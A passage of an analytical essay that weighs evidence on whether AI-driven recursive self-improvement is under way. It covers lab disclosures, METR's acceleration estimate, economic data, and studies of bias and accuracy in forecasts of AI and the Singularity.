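The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure next. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing everything else exactly would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

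### What the companies disclose

The companies that could best measure efficiency progress have mostly published how much of their research AI does instead. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company says Claude takes part in more than 90% of the work in some way, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

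To produce the index, Anthropic's staff divided model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published the totals but not the tasks or the individual ratings, so Tadepalli had to use METR's test tasks instead.

A rise from 1% to 26% in five months implies a smaller speed-up than it may seem to. If AI did its 26% instantly, the staff moved to the other 74%, and no task could substitute for another, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping people with the rest of their work.

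OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that before June, AI agents in the research organisation worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

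Three agent-days are worth less than three researcher-days, though. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time.

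Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments. Nobody set either change as a target, so these signs of change are less likely to be inflated than a count of agent hours.

None of these figures gives the rate of efficiency progress. Outsiders generally attribute to software whatever improvement compute can't explain, so they need to know how much compute went into training each model. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of this compute are uncertain for models since 2024. Overestimating the compute used for recent models makes estimates of software progress and r too low, and underestimating it makes them too high.

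### How much faster progress has become

Research effort matters here only if it makes AI better sooner. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of whether this was happening at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase.

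This is the best evidence so far that the loop is having a substantial effect. METR is independent of Anthropic, and according to thezvi its team hadn't expected much acceleration. It also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed much, apart from one jump.

But outsiders can't check the result properly. METR found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding before publication. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify, but says the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive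 for secrecy, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic chose to supply while it was preparing to sell shares.

METR had disagreed with Anthropic earlier in the year, finding that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people generally have in judging such things. The report had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the company's evidence was not public.

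Staff surveys are hard to convert into estimates of overall progress, even when people answer them accurately. Anthropic's staff reported in the spring that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that AI would have to help them roughly ten times as much as that to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that it would be enough for people to work about five times as fast. If METR is right that the pace had roughly doubled by November, mostly because of AI, Redwood's guess looks much closer, unless Claude had become about ten times as helpful within a few months.

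### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration could sustain itself if each one-point gain in AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines scores from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

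The gain so far appears to be smaller than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even four times is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points.

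Their conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold is probably right, but it depends on disputed figures. They assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is correct and research effort grows as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that Anthropic's survey implies. Raising the threshold is just as easy to justify. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, the threshold is higher than 15%.

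An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If half of a fourfold gain, that is, one doubling, came during the last five points, the recent gain would be almost exactly 15% a point. Nobody has published figures detailed enough to tell. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because better models help researchers more, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. (The latter group includes senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, who know more than outsiders and have more at stake.)

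Researchers lack the ordinary business records they need to estimate r properly, which would show how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form. This requirement would also make it harder for a company to publish a measure only when it makes the company look good.

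### The wider economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for the Singularity in economic statistics, where companies have less control over the evidence. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that if information technology could replace other inputs easily enough, its growth would eventually make the whole economy accelerate. Productivity should then grow faster and faster, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital.

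Most of his tests came out negative. A few trends were moving toward a singularity, but so slowly that he thought they would take about a century to reach the levels associated with one. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's figures predate ChatGPT, but the economic evidence since then hasn't clearly overturned his result. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI's measured contribution to economic output is still small compared with what the systems can do. In a 2026 survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

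These results are strong evidence that an economic explosion had not started when the researchers collected their data. They are much weaker evidence about I. J. Good's loop, which only needs AI to be good at AI research. Anthropic could double the pace of its own progress, as METR thinks it has, without a noticeable effect on other industries. An intelligence explosion would probably appear in national statistics only after firms had worked out how to use the results, so anyone who waits for Nordhaus's tests to turn positive may not learn of it until it is well under way.

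### Sixty years without an explosion

I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and sixty years later nobody had observed even sustained recursive self-improvement. Some sceptics argue that people should treat the idea as speculation because it has had plenty of time to come true and hasn't.

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are little evidence for or against Good being right. His argument starts with a machine that can do AI research, and for nearly all of that time no such machine existed. We would therefore expect no explosion in those years whether or not such a machine would cause one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The record is, however, strong evidence against Good's guess that the machine would arrive by 2000, and against the view that building it would be easy.

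The claim about self-improvement is also out of date, at least if self-improvement includes work in which people still take part. AI now does a measurable share of the research that produces better AI. According to Anthropic, no system yet builds its successor unaided, and nobody has shown that this loop could keep accelerating without more chips and staff. Sceptics can still say that no intelligence explosion has happened, though something resembling the start of one has.

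Skeptics can argue that AI's growing role in research is ordinary. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, records that some observers saw this role as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Programmers have used software to write software since the first compilers of the 1950s, and each generation of tools helped to build the next without causing an intelligence explosion. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly predicted that AI would far surpass people at completing coding tasks but would not cause "seismic shifts" in the nature of whole fields.

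That forecast was only partly right. OpenAI's researchers still have to wait for computing power and decide what to work on, much as it implied. But AI took over a quarter of a laboratory's research work within five months, which no compiler ever did, so the change is hard to call mundane.

Years without a Singularity will be stronger evidence against it from now on, because a condition that was missing for most of the past sixty years is close to being met. If OpenAI has its automated researcher in 2028, and two or three years later models are improving no faster than when it arrived, believers will have much more to explain than they did in 1995. They could reasonably blame a shortage of chips only if somebody had measured how much the shortage slowed progress.

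## Whether forecasts follow the forecaster's wishes

The charge that people forecast what they hope for is also a factual claim, and it is much easier to test than a claim about r because a researcher needs only a list of forecasts and some facts about the people who made them.

### Just in time to live forever

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She compared the dates that people had publicly predicted for this with the years in which they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, who described her 1993 talk in a book, recalled that the dates matched in every case.

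Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general law in 2007. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he stated that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. He named the Maes–Garreau law after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies.

Maes kept no data, so nobody can check her result. Kelly gathered all the dated predictions of the Singularity he could find, and in about half of them the forecaster would live to see it, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. Even with this generous assumption, which gives a forty-year-old another sixty years, the other half of the forecasts fell after the forecaster's death.

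Maes's talk suggested that forecasters put the great event just before their own deaths, which is a stricter claim than Kelly's law. Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, turned seventy in 2018 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. That date doesn't fit Maes's version and only just fits Kelly's. I. J. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine by 2000, when he would be 83, which fits quite well. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early date of 2021 fell in his early forties.

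A predicted date near the end of the forecaster's life also needn't reflect a wish. Kelly pointed out that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so their forecasts tend to stop there. Brooks, a sceptic about rapid progress in AI, published dated predictions in 2018 that included the category "Not In My Lifetime". He said he ended them at 1 January 2050 because he would then be 95 and, he suspected, too exhausted to keep arguing about them.

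### What the dates show

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether forecasters tend to date human-level AI close to their own expected deaths. Of the 257 AI predictions they collected, going back to the 1950s, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something Armstrong could convert to one. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about nine would have fallen in that range by chance.

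Sotala worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, whose researchers had assembled the predictions, so people accused of wishful forecasting were partly investigating themselves. But they published their data, and other people used it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that in a later version of the data set, the correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they expected to wait for AI was −0.017. If everyone expected to live to eighty and predicted that AI would arrive that year, a thirty-year-old would say fifty years, a seventy-year-old would say ten, and the correlation would be −1. At −0.017, age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the forecasts.

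This is good evidence that the strict law doesn't describe forecasts of human-level AI in general, but weaker evidence that no forecaster follows it. In a sample of 55, a true correlation of −0.2 could easily come out as zero, so a minority of forecasters may have been doing what Maes described.

The correlation also wouldn't reveal a wish that had the same effect at every age. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 of the 95 forecasts put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Nearly everyone under sixty can hope to live another twenty years, so people of thirty and fifty might both choose that figure because they want to live to see AI. Armstrong and Sotala mention another possible reason, unrelated to death, which is that twenty years is soon enough to make forecasters' work seem important but far enough off that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire.

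The most serious gap is that a wish may affect whether someone expects human-level AI at all, without affecting the date they predict. Suppose that 100 people long to escape death and 100 don't, and that 40 of the first group and 10 of the second expect human-level AI. If all 50 look at the same chart of computing power and predict it in twenty years, their dates won't show the wish's effect, even though it made people four times as likely to believe.

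Armstrong and Sotala's data couldn't show an effect like this, because they included only people who gave a date. In an earlier post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong notes that in the early days of computing many people were willing to call AI impossible, and so gave no date. A commenter added that people are more likely to make a public forecast if they think AI is near.

The result is also about human-level AI, which wouldn't directly save anybody from dying. AI Impacts thinks the law may still hold for mind uploading and the Singularity, where the forecaster's own survival is more clearly at stake. The main evidence that it holds for uploading is still a talk whose data no longer exist.

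### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts. This was a mistake, though it does not affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One possible entry was "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the column as a list of who was an expert.

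An expert who explained his reasoning could therefore count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good, Brooks and Hans Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison, so the agreement between the two sides is less surprising. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field. Among people working on AGI, 54% of forecasts put it 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else, and half of that last group's forecasts put AGI more than 75 years away. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but they suggest that people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most likely to expect it fairly soon. They may have known more about it, or gone into the field because they already thought AGI was near, or wanted to feel that they hadn't wasted their careers.

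### What people want and what they believe

That data set did not record what the forecasters wanted. Field (2025) asked about both forecasts and wishes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said when, if ever, people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

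People who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly, while people who never wanted it built gave it 1.8. This gap could appear if people believed whatever suited their hopes, but it could also appear if they were reasoning well, since anyone who trusts the off switch has less to fear from building AGI soon.

A correlation between belief and preference doesn't show which came first. The man with the house by the river may be sure it won't flood because he has bought it, or he may have bought it because he was already sure. A third factor, such as a generally trusting temperament, may have produced both the belief and the preference. We can't distinguish these possibilities using Field's survey, because respondents gave their opinions and their preferences in the same sitting.

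Their jobs went with their beliefs too. These are the average ratings for four of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
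| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

A simple story about hope or money doesn't fit these figures. The safety researchers mostly wanted AGI to come later, yet they were the readiest to believe that existing methods could produce it. Industry staff were the least ready, although one might expect their employers to gain from the idea. (They were engineers and researchers from industry generally, not only from the companies trying to build AGI.)

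A critic could reply that safety researchers need AGI to be possible soon for their work to matter, and that industry staff would rather not think of their products as dangerous. Both explanations are plausible, but the critic would be offering them after seeing the forecasts, so neither has been tested as a prediction.

The groups are also very small. All nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the work.

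Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk has more to do with unfamiliarity than with disagreement. Among people who knew the idea of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Here too, the causation could run the other way, because worried people read more about what worries them.

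In the survey's one experiment, Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts, then asked for the ratings again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story. Opinions moved only slightly, and by about the same amount whichever text people had read. This is some evidence that brief exposure to the arguments doesn't change experts' minds, but a few minutes' reading is very different from spending years among colleagues who agree with one another.

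### Inside and outside the AI companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked directly about the loop that Good described. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

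Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed more about the path to automating AI research. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear one, while the academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, but one PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with a groundbreaking idea.

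One possible explanation for the gap is selection. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect an intelligence explosion, and that 30% of those believers take jobs at AI companies but only 5% of the others do. Then, without anyone changing their mind, 60 of the 100 researchers at the companies would be believers, compared with fewer than one in six of those outside.

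Company researchers may also know more. A former researcher at one of the companies said that people inside them had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false, which is a good reason to distrust the next such argument. Company researchers may instead have absorbed the opinions of the people who pay and promote them. The teacher from earlier should trust them more than the academics if better information explains the gap, and less if social pressure explains it.

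People who have left the companies might help separate these explanations, since they saw the evidence but no longer depend on the salary. The four in this study had mixed views, but four people are too few to show much. Some may also have left because they disagreed, and former employees may still own shares.

The sample probably leaned towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. They also looked for people who disagreed, but researchers who think the subject is silly have little reason to discuss it for an hour.

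### Fear of death and the need for meaning

None of these studies included questions about dying. Psychologists have asked people about it, but usually in connection with mind uploading, and usually to find out who approves of uploading.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) describes four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read a story about a scientist who swaps his brain cells for tiny machines, copies his mind to a computer and wakes up inside it. In the study that measured fear of death, with 221 people in Finland, people who feared death more approved slightly more of what he did. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety was associated with 0.15 points more approval, also on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.29).

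That effect is small. People who felt sexual disgust more easily tended to disapprove, and when the researchers controlled for this, the effect fell to 0.11 and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. An interest in science fiction predicted approval more strongly, at about 0.3, and did so across the studies. People who have read many novels about uploaded minds are presumably less shocked by the idea, whatever they feel about death.

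If uploading is a substitute for heaven, people who already expect an afterlife should be less attracted to it. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern among 1,007 people. Approval of uploading averaged 4.58 out of 7 among those who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. The more people felt that their own lives mattered in the larger scheme of things, the less they approved (a correlation of −0.19). Both results are in the direction John Horgan's theory predicts, but neither is large. The correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

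But approving of uploading is different from expecting it. Horgan finds the promises of the Singularity attractive but doesn't believe them. The participants were also members of the public, and most have probably never made a forecast about AI. Laakasuo said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that a companion study was "not about individuals who self-identify as transhumanists", the people critics usually have in mind.

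Laakasuo and colleagues summarise two earlier studies on life extension that bear more directly on whether wishes shape belief. In one, very religious people rated medical immortality as less plausible than less religious people did. In the other, atheists who read about the possibility of extending life became less afraid of death. This suggests that the idea can meet a psychological need, as critics say, but it doesn't show that anyone believes it for that reason.

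*Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* asked about freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Fear of death had a correlation of only 0.031 with finding the idea exciting and intending to look into it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The wish to see the future had a higher correlation, 0.164. If fear of death drives interest in any technology, it should drive interest in this one, so critics who attribute belief in the Singularity to fear may be underrating curiosity.

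Maes noticed that the colleagues who hoped to upload themselves were all men. She wondered whether pregnancy and birth gave women a more concrete sense of living on. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*, a set of four studies with 5,000 students, found that men were more in favour of indefinite life extension, while women were more likely to believe in an afterlife. This fits the idea that people who expect one kind of immortality have less need for another. Interest in science fiction may better explain the difference over uploading. When Laakasuo's team in Finland accounted for this interest, they no longer found a clear difference between men's and women's approval of uploading.

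Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, called studies of the Singularity itself "virtually nonexistent". They surveyed 159 Americans and found that more religious people expected somewhat worse consequences from it (a correlation of 0.21). They asked how people felt about the Singularity and what it would bring, but not how likely it was, and they didn't measure fear of death.

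The closest evidence on belief in catastrophe is a study of beliefs about the end of the world. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of 1,409 Americans thought the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and humans were causing it saw greater danger in a range of global threats, including technological ones. Fear of AI could therefore be one expression of a general expectation of doom. But reading about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI could equally have led people to expect the end.

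In the same study, people who thought that God controls the end of the world were less likely to support measures to prevent it. People who fear AI mostly want somebody to stop it, and critics who trace that fear to the Book of Revelation have to explain the difference.

Awe at technology can also come from contact with it. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports that a day-long seminar on AI led 76 business executives to believe that automation lets humans "break" the laws of nature. A critic who didn't know about the seminar might have attributed that belief to a religious longing the executives already had.

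No study appears to have measured both people's fear of death or need for meaning and how probable they think an intelligence explosion is. Horgan's theory has some weak support as an explanation of who likes the idea of uploading, but it remains a conjecture about who expects AI to improve itself.

### Money, status and company

Money is a more obvious motive than fear of death, and much easier to document. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", so they have to manage investors' expectations and show growth. Sceptical participants thought this encouraged the companies to exaggerate. An executive who tells investors that AI will soon improve itself may sincerely believe it, may have talked himself into it, or may be saying it only to raise money. We can't tell from his statement which is true, because he would say the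 same thing in each case.

Commercial interest doesn't always lead people to expect an intelligence explosion, either. A professor from China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to build applications and make money, and that people there tended not to think an explosion was possible. This is one person's impression of a very large industry. But if it is right, critics need to explain why the desire for profit would produce this belief in California and not in China. Part of the answer may be that a company selling useful software has less need to make grand predictions than one asking for billions before it has made a profit.

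Researchers on both sides work where their own view is the comfortable one. Staff at the AI companies said that their leaders bring up recursive self-improvement and encourage them to discuss it. A PhD student said that anyone who raises it in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics worry about losing funding. A young academic who privately expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to keep quiet, so academics may be less sceptical than they sound. They also have a good reason for doubt, because their field has a long history of broken promises.

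Well-known critics also have reputations to protect. Brooks deliberately put his at risk by publishing predictions with dates and inviting people to hold him to them. This gave him a good reason to think carefully before publishing, but also a reason to interpret doubtful cases in his own favour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have the same reason to favour their own forecast, since they put it in the title of a book.

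For each of these motives, the interviews document the pressure much better than its effect:

| Influence | What participants reported | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Money at AI companies | Companies depend on investors and have reason to promise a lot | That this changes what researchers believe, and not only what companies announce |
| Status at AI companies | Leaders encourage discussion of self-improvement | That staff adopt the belief in order to get on |
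| Status in universities | People who discuss an explosion risk ridicule | That this makes academics doubt it, and doesn't merely keep them quiet |
| Selection | Believers often move from universities to AI companies | How much of the difference in opinion this accounts for |

A fairly simple study could help explain the gap in forecasts. Researchers could ask people for their forecasts when they apply for jobs at AI companies and again a year later, including those who turn down offers. If recruits already expect an intelligence explosion before they start work, selection explains much of the gap. If their estimates rise only after they join, they have either learned something or come under pressure to agree. Comparing staff who own similar numbers of shares, some with access to unreleased models and some without, would help to show which.

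## How past forecasts turned out, and ways to limit bias

If people forecast the Singularity because they want it, they should tend to predict events too early, while people who want ordinary life to go on should tend to predict them too late. Both biases can be tested by comparing the date in each forecast with the date the event happened.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to check his predictions. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to rate his 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale. Of the ratings from nine volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, or 127 of 147 in another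 version.

Some of the gap between the 94% Kurzweil gave himself and the roughly 40% other people gave him may be innocent. He divided his text into predictions differently, a vague prediction looks truer to its author than to a stranger, and some volunteers may not have known how advanced the newest technology was. But he also had a large financial stake in the result. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision, and one of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training. People other than the forecaster should therefore grade the predictions.

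His predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers rated 24% of them true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images so realistic that the other person seemed to be in the room. Errors like this are in the direction critics would expect, since Kurzweil predicted the technology too early.

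The errors are not independent, though. Wrongly expecting virtual reality to be everywhere can produce a dozen false predictions. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, which matters more for an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows what score an ordinary well-informed person would have got, since finding out would have required asking people in 1999 which of the predictions they agreed with. One reader remembered noting this in the margins of the book in high school, but didn't have the book at hand.

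### A forecast that was too slow

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s seems to have erred in the other direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when companies would have that much available. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

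Cotra's calculation used "effective compute", which is a company's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 version of the model, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox found that it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Crox's figure was 200%.

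An error like this compounds. Growth that takes 23 years at the slower rate takes a little over 12 at the faster one. Davidson's version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a central date of 2043. With Crox's figures, it gives 2030.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a single study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than this, gave her reasons, and admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. A longing for the Singularity should have led her to raise the figure rather than lower it.

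Two of Cotra's critics saw part of the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithms as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, which looks right, but part of his reason was that he thought somebody would replace the existing methods. Alexander thinks those methods instead improved faster than Cotra expected.

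Alexander's judgment of the date is less well supported than his judgment of the inputs. Researchers have measured the growth of effective compute, but he judged the 2050s too late by comparing them with forecasters' current beliefs, which could also be wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* also objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can measure that error until an AGI exists and people agree that it is one.

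### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), reported in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

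The individual forecasts varied a lot in accuracy. The forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The forecasters were fairly strict with themselves. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75% in February, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category and reported the lower figure. They had more room to be generous when judging the scenario's prose, with verdicts such as "fairly accurate". An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, now follows the same predictions and shows the evidence for and against each one, as *AI 2027 Tracker one year of predictions vs reality* explains.

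In February, one of the categories behind schedule was how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters' starting estimate was too high because they wrote before METR's trial found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

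So people whose critics accuse them of excitement predicted progress that was too slow on the quantity closest to I. J. Good's loop. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate, however, and the low end of METR's range would have surprised them much less.

### Superforecasters, experts and mathematics

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of making accurate predictions. Few of them have careers that depend on AI, so they come close to the indifferent expert whom the teacher would like to consult. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. They include four about AI benchmarks, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually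 happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

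On all four questions, both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the people with less at stake were less accurate, even though they had no motive to exaggerate. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were.

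Progress in mathematics has since outpaced more optimistic forecasts too. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts on AI in science from 277 experts between August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help in November 2026.

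The experts gave the event a 60% chance by 2040, so its happening doesn't make them wrong. But it took little more than one year, and they had allowed about fifteen. If the yearly chance had been constant, their forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, made a much less accurate prediction. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes him as writing that large language models are "not going to magically sprout new capabilities". His better-known argument, that AI companies lose too much money, is about finance, so a proof doesn't refute it.

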